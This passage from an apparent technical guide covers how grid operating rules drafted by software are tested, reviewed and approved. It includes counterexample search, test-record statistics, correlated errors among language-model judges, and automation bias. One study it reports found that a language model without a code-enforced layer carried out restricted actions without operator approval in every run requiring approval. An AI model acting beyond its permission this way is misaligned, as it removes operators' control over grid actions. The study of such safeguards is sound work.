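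### Searching for a counterexample

Replay covers only states that have occurred, and an unsafe state may not be among them. A counterexample search looks for one deliberately. For a rule with condition C, the program searches for a grid state that meets four requirements:

1. It satisfies C.
2. It satisfies the power-flow equations, so the flows and voltages are physically consistent.
3. It obeys the rule.
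4. It breaks a safety limit, either immediately or after the loss of one more element.

If a state can satisfy the rule but exceed the fitted limit, the rule is unsafe as written. For interface K, condition C is that line A is out and line B is in service. Suppose that under this condition plant P's output, G, is 350 MW and the flow across the interface is 1,150 MW. This state satisfies the 1,200 MW rule, but the fitted limit, 900 + 0.6G, is 1,110 MW at that output, so the flow is 40 MW too high.

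The fitted formula has errors of up to 40 MW in the five cases it was fitted to, so the program should check the counterexample with an N-1 simulation. The simulation would probably confirm it, because the simulated limits on either side were 1,095 MW at G = 300 and 1,100 MW at G = 400, both well below 1,150 MW.

To run the search as an optimisation, let h(x) be the largest percentage by which grid state x exceeds any safety limit, before or after any single loss. The program maximises h(x) over all states that meet the first three requirements. Any such state with a positive h(x) is a counterexample. If the true maximum is zero or less, the rule is safe in every state the search covers.

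A counterexample also helps an engineer repair the rule. If the counterexample has G = 350 MW, the engineer might restrict the fixed limit to times when G is at least 500 MW, or replace it with the fitted formula and a safety margin, and then search again. The next counterexample might have a capacitor bank out of service. If every repair adds another exception, the fixed limit is probably a bad description of the interface, and someone should study the interface again.

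The engineer also has to decide which states the program may search. Without bounds, it will find impossible ones, such as full solar output at midnight. If the bounds are last year's highest and lowest values, it will miss conditions that are new this year. Meng and colleagues suggest adding faults, extreme weather and missing data.

A search can fail to find a counterexample even when one exists. Because the AC power flow equations are nonlinear, a search that keeps moving towards larger violations can get stuck at a local peak and miss a worse state elsewhere. Starting from many different points reduces this risk. Some methods can prove that no counterexample exists by ruling out whole regions of states, but they are often too slow for a large grid. Such a proof applies only to the grid model, so it may not hold for the real grid if the model contains errors.

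### What a clean test record is worth

If an exhaustive search is impractical, a company can test the rule on random states and ask how much a record of zero failures proves. Suppose the rule fails in a share p of the states from which the program samples. If it draws n states independently, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

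(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in 300 tests gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and zero in 3,000 gives 0.1%. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. To show that a rule fails in fewer than one state in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. That may be feasible with power flow calculations but is much slower with dynamic simulations.

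The bound assumes independent tests. Suppose line A was out for 12 hours on each of ten days, with a snapshot every five minutes. Treating all 1,440 snapshots as independent gives a bound of 0.2%, but snapshots from the same day are nearly identical. If each day amounts to one test, n is 10 and the exact bound is about 26%.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests an assistant that lets operators query a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. The assistant followed four safety rules in all 1,416 runs, including one that actions with side effects need the operator's approval. The paper gives an approximate 95% lower bound of 99.8% on compliance. This agrees with the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/1,416, or 0.2%, when no failures are observed.

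But those runs covered only 118 tasks, each repeated three times on four language models. If breaches depended mainly on the task, the effective number of tests would be closer to 118, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.2% to about 2.5%. A stronger reason for confidence is that ordinary program code enforces the four rules, and the language model can't bypass it.

Engineers who repair a rule after each failure also need to test the revised rule on new states, because they can't count a clean record on the states they used to repair it.

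Even 3,000 independent tests cover only the distribution of states that the program sampled. Suppose all the samples came from periods when plant P produced more than 500 MW. The 1,200 MW rule might pass every test, giving an upper bound of 0.1%. If a generator at the plant then breaks down and G stays at 350 MW all winter, any flow between about 1,110 and 1,200 MW is unsafe, and operators might run in that range every evening. The 0.1% bound applies only to the earlier states. Another 30,000 tests on states like those would lower it to 0.01% without reducing the danger at the plant's new output.

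### Language models with a solver behind them

Several recent systems test a language model's suggestions in a simulation before they reach the operator. In the eGridGPT design, a program tries the suggested actions on a digital twin, a simulation that the program updates with data from the live grid, and filters out harmful ones. The operator can then add a complication, such as a communication failure, and the program simulates and filters again. The operator makes the final decision, partly because eGridGPT can't be legally accountable.

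This is still mostly a plan. The only result Choi and colleagues reported was the name matching. Mylonas and colleagues, who built a rival system, credit eGridGPT with only partial safeguards because its report describes validation but no mechanism for blocking suggestions at run time. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the same laboratory under its new name, again proposes combining AI, a digital twin and advanced displays to help operators.

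Under Rojas and colleagues' design rule, a system may report a number only if a trusted program calculated it and it passed explicit checks. Otherwise the system must report that it failed. They had three language models calculate power flows on the test grid with 118 connection points. Without a solver, the models were wrong by an average of 54 to 99 MW per line. With a solver, the error was below 0.003 MW, which Rojas and colleagues note is to be expected when the solver does the calculating. The result mainly shows that the models could call the solver and report its numbers accurately.

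Repairing a grid proved harder. GridDebugAgent, Rojas and colleagues' system for this task, fully repaired 17 of 39 test cases and cut the total number of limit violations from 497 to 237. It repaired 8 of 13 cases on a grid with 14 connection points but only 3 of 13 on one with 57, and real transmission grids have thousands. It used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so a newer one might do better. Rojas and colleagues counted a repair only after rerunning the power flow, regardless of the language model's output. A control room should do the same with any rule that proposes a remedy.

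The assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built goes further by not letting the language model write any numbers. The model chooses which analysis to run, and ordinary code inserts each figure into the answer with its unit and time. When they removed this protective layer, simulation results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of answers, and the model carried out restricted actions without approval in all 45 runs that required approval.

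With the layer in place, the main model completed 93.7% of its tasks, so about one run in 16 still failed even though every displayed number came from the simulation. A simulated value can still be the wrong one for the task, such as the flow for the wrong day. Solvers can also produce errors. Rojas and colleagues call a tool "trusted" when its assumptions are explicit and engineers can check its output; they do not mean that it is infallible.

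These studies test answers or actions in particular grid states. A rule must hold in every state its condition covers, so a company using one of these designs would need to add a search for counterexamples.

### A second language model as judge

Grid simulations can't show whether a rule reflects its ticket. Companies could have a second language model compare the two, which is inexpensive and would catch some errors, but it may misread the same phrase the way the first model did.

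*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much models' errors overlapped when they judged which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors.

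Suppose two such judges are each wrong on 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases (0.08²). With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%, so the second judge is also wrong on roughly 60% of the cases the first gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that shared errors occurred at 7.7 times the independent rate, close to the ratio in this example.

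They also estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. The three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges (five smaller models with two prompts each) had an average correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found the leading models about as correlated across companies as within one. More capable judges make fewer errors, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, so a second capable judge is more likely to share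 the errors that remain.

Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent evidence but does not always improve decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge outperformed the panel.

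Some shared errors may involve the words that matter most in operating rules, such as "not" and "if", which set negation and scope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different class of judging model, including one whose vendor had warned that it might read scope and negation too literally. Language models explicitly instructed to attend to both still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. The study could not determine why, and literal reading is only one possible explanation, but a judge with this weakness could easily mishandle "Not valid if B out".

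None of these studies used control-room rules, so a company should measure how often its judges miss the same errors on its own rules. It could take 200 rules that engineers have verified, plant one known error in half of them, and record which errors each judge misses. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. If both judges miss most of the planted errors that drop an exception, their agreement on a new draft is weak evidence that the draft has kept its exception.

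A judge's objection is a good reason to send a draft back, but a draft that a judge approves should still go through every other check. A company also shouldn't use disagreement between judges alone to choose which drafts people review, because *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that such disagreement is unreliable for this.

When a draft reaches an operator, it should come with its test results, including the failed and undecided runs. Meng and colleagues warn that reporting only successful runs overstates reliability. For interface K, the most useful entry might be "G = 350 MW, flow 1,150 MW, voltage too low after loss of line C", because an operator who knows the grid can say whether that state is likely this winter.

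## How operators review rules and how often they miss errors

An operator reviewing the draft rule for interface K has the dispatch ticket, the draft and the machine test results, which include a failure when plant P produces 350 MW. The operator has to decide whether colleagues on later shifts, who will see only the finished rule, can safely follow it. In experiments in aviation and medicine, people checking a machine's output missed many of its errors, so an operator's signature on a rule does not prove that the operator found every error.

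### Reviewing the interface K rule

The operator reads the ticket and notes its limit, condition, exception and remedy before opening the draft. A fluent draft suggests one interpretation, and someone who reads it first will probably interpret the ticket the same way.

The operator then checks the condition separately from the limit, because a familiar number can make the whole sentence look right. A simple test is to pick a few grid states and ask whether the rule would apply in each. The rule should apply when only line A is out, send operators to the planning engineers when lines A and B are both out, and not apply when both are in service. The operator also checks whether anything on the ticket was specific to that Tuesday.

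Reviewers also have to ask whether the ticket's writer meant megawatts, whether the 1,200 limit applies to power flowing in both directions, and where that figure came from. They need to check the remedy too, because G2 may already be at its minimum output at night, in which case operators could not reduce it further.

Then the operator looks at the counterexample from the machine tests and judges how likely that state is to occur. If plant P runs at about 350 MW on most winter weekends, the draft rule would allow an unsafe flow several times a month.

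Missing cases are the hardest errors to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, notes that a reviewer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in a draft points to a controlling precedent it leaves out. The paper concludes that a reviewer can find the missing precedent only by redoing the work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI models and two commercial review tools on them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Human reviewers seem to have the same weakness. *For the record*, a review of machine-made clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

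For an interface limit, redoing the work would mean a new study. A fixed list of cases that the reviewer must check for every such limit takes less work but is less complete. The cases include plant P being off, a capacitor bank being out, G2 being at its minimum, the flow reversing, and demand being very low. For each case, the reviewer points to the words in this rule, or in another approved rule, that cover it. If there are none, the rule has a gap. The list will also be incomplete, so somebody should add to it whenever an incident or an override reveals a new case.

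The review ends in one of five decisions.

| Decision | When it fits | How it could arise for interface K |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The source, the tests and the reviewer's knowledge agree | Plant P can't run below 500 MW, so the counterexample is impossible |
| Correct | The draft misstates a sound source | The draft gives the limit in amperes |
| Narrow | The rule is safe in only some of the grid states it covers | The limit is too high when plant P produces little |
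| Reject | The source doesn't support a standing rule | The ticket's writer explains that 1,200 was a guess for that day |
| Request a study | Nobody can settle the question from existing evidence | Plant P is about to close |

In this example, the operator narrows the rule by adding "only when plant P produces at least 500 MW", which excludes the counterexample at 350 MW. The simulated limit at 500 MW was 1,230 MW, which is 30 MW above the fixed limit of 1,200 MW.

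The addition isn't enough by itself. As written, the rule now sets no limit when plant P produces 480 MW, and an operator in a hurry could take that as permission to go higher. The reviewer must therefore state what applies below 500 MW. One cautious choice is the fitted formula with its 40 MW offset, 860 + 0.6G, which gives 1,070 MW when G, the plant's output, is 350 MW. The rule also needs an upper bound, because the simulations stopped at 700 MW. Since reviewers can mistype numbers too, an edited rule should go through the machine tests again.

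### What operators and engineers each know

Operators know things about the grid that studies don't include. On the fictional grid, they might know that plant P often runs low at weekends, that G2 takes 40 minutes to respond on a cold morning, or that the meter on line C sticks. They also know how their colleagues write tickets, so they can recognise "ring planning" as an order. A planning engineer without this knowledge could approve a remedy that works in the simulation but is too slow in the control room.

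Protection engineers know the current or voltage at which each device disconnects a line, and which automatic schemes will act before an operator can. In 2006, E.ON's operators did not know that the two ends of the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line had different protection settings. If someone had asked them to review a written rule for that line, they could not have learned the missing setting by reading the rule carefully.

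Planning engineers know which cases a study covered, what its model assumed, and what the company is about to build or close. For interface K, the planning engineer could point out that the formula with its offset supports 1,200 MW only when plant P produces about 567 MW or more. The operator's threshold of 500 MW agrees with the simulation but leaves less margin than the offset method would. The planning engineer may also be the only one of the three who knows that plant P will close on 31 March.

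If all three reviewers sign the whole rule, each may assume that the others checked the difficult parts. It is better to send each person a question from their own field. The protection engineer can say at what current line C disconnects at each end, the planning engineer can say whether the study included plant P below 500 MW, and the operator can say whether G2 can reduce its output within ten minutes at night.

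### How many rules need review

The review workload depends on how the software drafts the rules. A company that runs its old tickets through a language model gets one large batch of drafts, then a few at a time. If the batch contains 200 drafts and each takes half an hour to review, one person needs 100 hours, which is manageable over a few months. Other software refits a formula for each interface every 15 minutes. At half an hour per formula, review would take 48 hours a day for each interface, so people can check only a sample.

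Knowledge graphs present a similar problem. The largest graph of Chinese fault-handling plans described earlier has 25,861 nodes and 54,824 links. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) timed people checking facts about films. On average, they took about 45 seconds to identify the person or film a fact was about and another 25 seconds to check the fact. At that speed, one person would need about 700 hours to check the whole fault-handling graph, and facts about substations probably take longer to check than facts about films.

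A random sample can estimate the error rate for much less work. The number of items to check is approximately

n = p(1 − p)z² / ε²

where p is the expected error rate, ε is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a company expects 5% of its drafted rules to be wrong and wants to know the figure to within 2 percentage points, it needs

n = 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.96² / 0.02² ≈ 457

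rules. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the sample. The formula assumes a very large collection. With only 400 rules in total, a standard correction reduces the sample to 214, which is still more than half of them. Sampling therefore saves a lot of work on a graph with 50,000 links and rather little on a small rulebook.

The number of facts people must check to estimate a large graph's accuracy hardly grows with the size of the graph. Gao and colleagues checked 174 facts from a film graph with more than two million and estimated its accuracy at 88%, give or take 4.85 points. The work took 3.53 hours. They then tried a faster design, which selects subjects at random, giving those with more facts a better chance, and checks only a few facts about each. Because people had to identify each subject only once, checking 178 facts about 24 subjects took 1.4 hours, with almost the same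 margin of error. In further tests, checking three to five facts per subject usually took the least time. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applies the same family of designs to links between names in a text and entries in a database, a step that control-room extraction also depends on.

A control room could group its drafted rules by interface in the same way. The reviewer would open the study for each interface once and check several rules against it. Grouping helps less if one misreading made every rule for that interface wrong, because the reviewer then learns little from the other wrong rules after finding the first.

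Gao and colleagues also worked out how to update an estimate as new facts arrive. The method that takes the least work keeps all the earlier checks and samples mainly from the new batch, which reduced the work by up to 80%. But it covers only additions to a graph. On a power grid, a fact checked in January may be false by April, and the January check would still count as a pass unless the company removes stale facts from the sample.

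The usual margin-of-error formula fails when nearly everything in the sample is correct. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, give the example of an auditor who checks 30 facts and finds them all correct. The formula puts the accuracy at 100% with no uncertainty, so the auditor stops, although the true accuracy is 90%. A second auditor finds 53 of 55 facts correct and gets an interval that runs up to 101%. Marchesin and Silvello recommend the Wilson interval instead. When all n facts are correct, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n / (n + 3.84), or about 89% for 30 facts. The margin of error is then more than 5 points, so an auditor who wants a 5-point margin has to check more facts.

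Later work has made the intervals easier to interpret and reduced the effort of sampling. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (2025) points out that the 95% in an ordinary confidence interval describes how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true accuracy over many repetitions. A 95% credible interval contains the true accuracy with 95% probability, given the sample and a stated starting assumption, which is what most managers think a confidence interval means.

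Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, asked whether language models could replace the human checkers. The models' estimates of a knowledge graph's accuracy were off by as much as 45%. They then used the models only to sort facts into groups that were probably good or probably bad, and had people check a sample from each group. This cut the cost of checking by 11% to 54%. If the models sort the facts badly, the saving shrinks, but the estimate stays unbiased because people judge the sampled facts and every group is sampled. This makes the method much safer than letting a model choose which rules go unreviewed.

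### Why a good average doesn't clear a single rule

If a sample shows that 98% of a company's 400 rules are right, about eight are wrong, but the estimate does not identify which ones. One could be the limit on interface K, where an error might black out a region. In the 98% figure, that rule counts the same as one about which office receives an outage notice.

The errors may also be concentrated in rules for rare emergencies, where they do the most harm. Gao and colleagues observed that subjects with many facts in a graph tended to have more accurate facts. If drafted rules follow the same pattern, those for common outages will be more accurate than those for rare emergencies, and the average accuracy will mostly reflect the common ones.

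*From Process to Evidence* argues that statistical methods do not apply to AI-generated legal documents at all, because each is a particular piece of writing and a judgment about one doesn't generalise to others. This is right about the decision to release a single rule, but too strong for a batch of rules that the same software drafted from similar tickets, because the batch's error rate is useful for judging the software.

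Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, gives a way to calculate when checking is worth the time. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error that is present, R the time to repair it, and c the cost of missing it, all in minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. Someone would have to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below that threshold.

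For interface K the threshold is far lower. Under the invented figures used earlier, treating an insecure state as secure has an expected cost of $250,000 for one outage, which equals 150,000 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. With κ at 30 minutes, the threshold is about 0.02%, and establishing an error rate that low would take about 15,000 reviews that find no errors. No company has 15,000 comparable interface rules, so somebody has to check this one individually. A practical policy is to sort the rules by consequence, review every rule in the top class, and sample the rest.

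### Experiments on automation bias

Individual review works only if the reviewer finds the errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can cause reviewers to miss them. None of the studies cited here measures how well people review operating rules extracted by software, so this section relies on evidence from other tasks.

In an early experiment with simulated flights, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students took part, half of them with the aid. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their instruments were always right.

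The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen. In a rule review, missing an event corresponds to overlooking a lost exception, and following a wrong directive to approving a wrong limit. Overall, the aid still helped students respond correctly to more events, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for the others. A company could likewise use software to get a better rulebook on average and still approve some wrong rules that an engineer working alone would have got right.

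Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

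Reviewing a drafted letter is probably the closest task to reviewing a drafted rule. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians on 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The epocrates summary reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edit, and that 13 to 15 of them did not adequately address the errors. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

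More encouragingly, *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may have worked better here than it did for the physicians reading replies they had not composed, because a clinician who has just dictated a note knows what it should contain. That explanation, if correct, supports reading the ticket before the draft.

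*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies of experts working in their own field found only weak bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people from the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public. Operators are trained and have to work with the rules they approve, so they may do better than Skitka's students. But the radiologists did badly even though they were also experts on a familiar task.

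There is less evidence from control rooms, partly because operators have had few such tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy" and names GridOptions, which offers operators a set of plans for relieving overloaded lines, as one of the first tools in actual use. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put 92 people, with an average age of 25, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They were split into four groups with different levels of support, including one advised by an AI system. Participants had to respond to alarms as they arrived, which is real control-room work but very different from reviewing a written rule.

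A company therefore shouldn't assume that its own miss rate matches any of these. But they do show that it can't assume a competent person who sees the correct information next to a wrong recommendation will usually notice the conflict.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

The main objection to human review is that it stops being a check once drafts arrive faster than people can read them. A named reviewer still approves every rule, but the software has in effect made the decision.

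Lijo's paper gives a simple model for testing this. It assumes that the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. The formula comes from the theory of searching for lost objects. For example, a reviewer might have five hours a day and need an average of 15 minutes to find an error, with one draft in ten being wrong.

| Drafts per day | Minutes per draft | Chance of finding an error | Wrong drafts approved per day |
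|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 86% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 15 | 63% | 0.74 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 39% | 2.43 |

With four times as many drafts, the reviewer makes about 18 times as many wrong approvals, because there are more errors and less time to find each one. Changing the invented inputs would change the exact figures but not the direction. None of the experiments above varied the number of drafts per reviewer, so this part of the objection rests more on arithmetic and common sense than on measurement.

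Misplaced trust can have the same effect without any time pressure. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked business briefs with nine figures each. When the instructions understated the drafting model's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may not respond as sharply, but the radiologists in Dratsch's study also made errors after ten correct suggestions in a row.

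Better drafting software may not reduce the share of errors that get through review. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate and weighs time against risk will spend less time on each draft as the software improves. With the earlier values (κ = 5, R = 10, c = 600), the reviewer spends about 12 minutes on a draft when 10% of drafts are wrong and less than one minute when 1% are wrong. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts get through with an error, and that share stays the same until the software is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time. This result is theoretical and depends on the shape of the detection curve. A company can avoid it by setting a minimum amount of checking for high-consequence rules.

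Approvals made in less time than it takes to read the ticket suggest that review has become a formality, as does a reviewer who never narrows a rule or asks for a study. A high approval rate is weaker evidence, because the drafts may be good.

### Measures that improve review

Limiting the number of drafts reviewed each day reduces the workload directly. If the reviewer in the table may take only ten drafts a day, the other 30 wait, and the current approved rules stay in force. This delay is acceptable for rules from old tickets. It isn't acceptable when the current rule is dangerous, so urgent corrections need to skip the queue, and somebody has to make sure that only urgent ones do.

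Reviewers can also judge the case before they see the software's draft. The operator reads the ticket, fills in a blank form with the condition, limit, exception and remedy, and then compares it with the draft. An exception missing from the draft would show up as a difference. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gave their own reading of each image before they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 points. Wrong feedback still lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, so some people abandoned correct judgments they had already made. The study cannot show how much worse they would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

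Filling in the form also repeats much of the labour the software was meant to save, so it makes sense for limits like the one on interface K but not for every rule about paperwork. The operator should have to give a reason for changing an answer after seeing the draft, because that is when a wrong draft can lead them to abandon a correct answer.

The evidence suggests that adding a second reviewer may not help. In a separate study of crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong directives. In Skitka's NASA report, 48 pairs and 48 individuals followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directives on the simulated flight task. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive had no effect, and neither did telling people that they must verify. The report also cites an earlier experiment in which people working in groups of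 three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

This is strong evidence against putting a second person in front of the same screen at the same time, though the second person in the crew study also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The evidence is weaker against a second review by someone with different knowledge who can't see the first decision. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first approval and misses 80% of what the first one missed, 32% get past both, so the company pays for two reviews to reduce missed errors from 40% to 32%. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, the best single system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, which shows the value of reviewers who miss different errors. For interface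 K, a protection engineer would be a better second reviewer than another operator from the same shift.

Training helped in the crew study, but only with one type of error. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI system's errors. Training is cheap enough to be worth doing, but a company shouldn't expect it to help reviewers find missing exceptions.

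Recorded reasons help whoever reviews the rule next, but they probably don't make the first reviewer more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed airline-style accountability on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful already. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signals that had not been there, so a reviewer could write "checked against the study" in good faith without having done it. The form should ask for details another person can verify, such as "study case G = 500 MW, limit 1,230 MW, grid model version 12".

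A company can also test its human reviewers with planted errors by mixing the altered drafts into the normal queue. Suppose the reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, along with 21 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers catch about 70% of them, so there were about 30 real errors and about nine are still in the approved rules. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The Wilson interval for the catch rate is 48% to 85%, so between about four and 23 real errors could remain.

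Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by interrupting long runs of correct drafts, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation table for Skitka's first experiment shows that students followed fewer wrong directives when they thought the aid gave them more often, but the accompanying text interprets the correlation in the opposite direction. The measurement is still useful, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. A changed digit is easy to plant and fairly easy to find, so the set should include deleted exceptions and missing conditions. Somebody must also keep a list of the planted drafts outside the review system and block their release, or the test could put a dangerous rule into the control room.

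A company can use the same results to set its daily limit on drafts. If reviewers find 80% of planted errors on days with ten drafts but only 50% on days with 20, then 20 is too many, regardless of what the approval records show.

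## Who approves a rule and under what obligations

A reviewer can judge a draft correct without having the authority to put it into use. On the fictional grid, an operator has reviewed the draft for interface K and narrowed it. With line A out and line B in, the limit is 1,200 MW when plant P produces 500 to 700 MW. When the plant produces between 300 and 500 MW, the limit is 860 + 0.6G, where G is its output in megawatts. The rule remains a candidate until someone with authority over the grid's limits releases it. The company will be responsible for the limit whether an engineer or a program drafted it.

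### From a reviewed draft to an approved rule

Grid companies can put limits drafted by software through their existing process for changing limits. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other government agencies, recommends this for AI systems that only give advice. "Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment.

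Each rule needs a named approver. The head of operations planning might approve an interface limit, while a shift manager could approve a rule about who receives outage notices. The approver confirms that the right people have answered the right questions, that someone has dealt with every failed test, and that nothing relevant has changed since the review, but doesn't repeat the review itself. Whoever drafted or reviewed the rule shouldn't also approve it.

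Before signing, the approver needs a calculation from an engineer who didn't work on the draft. This engineer starts from the grid model and the wording of the rule, sets plant P to 500 MW and the flow to 1,200 MW, and removes each grid element in turn. Reusing the original study's files would carry over any mistakes in them, such as a missing fault. The check should confirm the 30 MW margin, though the engineer may well find it too small.

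The rule then gets a version number, which should cover everything that has to change together. If the written limit rises from 1,000 to 1,200 MW but the on-screen alarm still sounds at 1,000 MW, operators will learn to ignore the alarm.

In shadow operation, the company runs the new rule beside current practice and records its advice without acting on it. Suppose the existing limit with line A out is a flat 1,000 MW. Operators keep to that limit while a program logs what the new rule would have allowed. On a day when plant P hovers around 500 MW, the log would show the new limit jumping between 1,200 and about 1,160 MW every few minutes, because the two halves of the rule give different limits at that point. People reading the rule would probably miss this, but operators would find it maddening. An engineer could remove the jump by using 860 + 0.6G over the whole range, and would then have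 to test the rule again.

The company should measure shadow operation by the hours in which the rule applied instead of the weeks that have passed. If line A is out for ten 12-hour days a year, three months of shadow operation contain 30 relevant hours on average and possibly none. Engineers can replay recorded outages to make up the shortfall. Even a long shadow record can't show how the grid behaves at 1,200 MW, because operators never let the flow go above 1,000 MW.

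A limited release provides the first evidence of how a rule performs in operation. Operators might work to 1,070 MW during the first outage, 1,140 MW during the second and the full limit during the third, with a planning engineer on hand. After each step, engineers compare the measured voltages with the study's predictions. If the voltage is clearly lower than predicted, they should look for an error in the grid model before allowing any more flow.

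A rule that lowers a limit should usually be approved faster. If engineers discover that the safe limit is 900 MW, three months of shadow operation would leave operators using the old, unsafe limit of 1,000 MW. The approver can release the lower figure as an interim limit and finish the checks afterwards, unless the lower flow creates another danger, as it did with high voltages in Spain.

Every shift has to practise the rule before its release, especially cases at the edge of the conditions it covers. For example, if plant P trips while producing 520 MW, the grid moves outside the range the engineers studied, and the crew has to know which limit then applies.

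The approver should also release a tested procedure for returning to the old rule. If the company withdraws the new rule while the flow across the interface is 1,180 MW, operators have to cut the flow by 180 MW to return to the old limit of 1,000 MW. That takes half an hour if generator G2 can reduce the flow by only 6 MW a minute. Somebody also has to check that the old limit is still safe, since it may have become outdated while the new one was in use.

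### Departing from a rule in an emergency

Companies need both the authority to approve a rule and the authority to depart from one, and they should keep the two separate. Approving a rule takes several people weeks, and the rule then binds every shift, while departing from it may take one person ten seconds.

Suppose the flow across interface K is at its limit and a fire crew asks the control room to switch off a nearby line immediately because people are working under it. Switching it off will push the flow 90 MW over the limit until G2's output comes down. An operator may reasonably decide to exceed the limit for 15 minutes, and there is no time to find the head of operations planning.

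Under US nuclear regulation, a licensed senior operator can approve a single emergency departure from a licence condition but can't change the licence. 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows the departure if protecting the public requires immediate action and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator before anyone acts.

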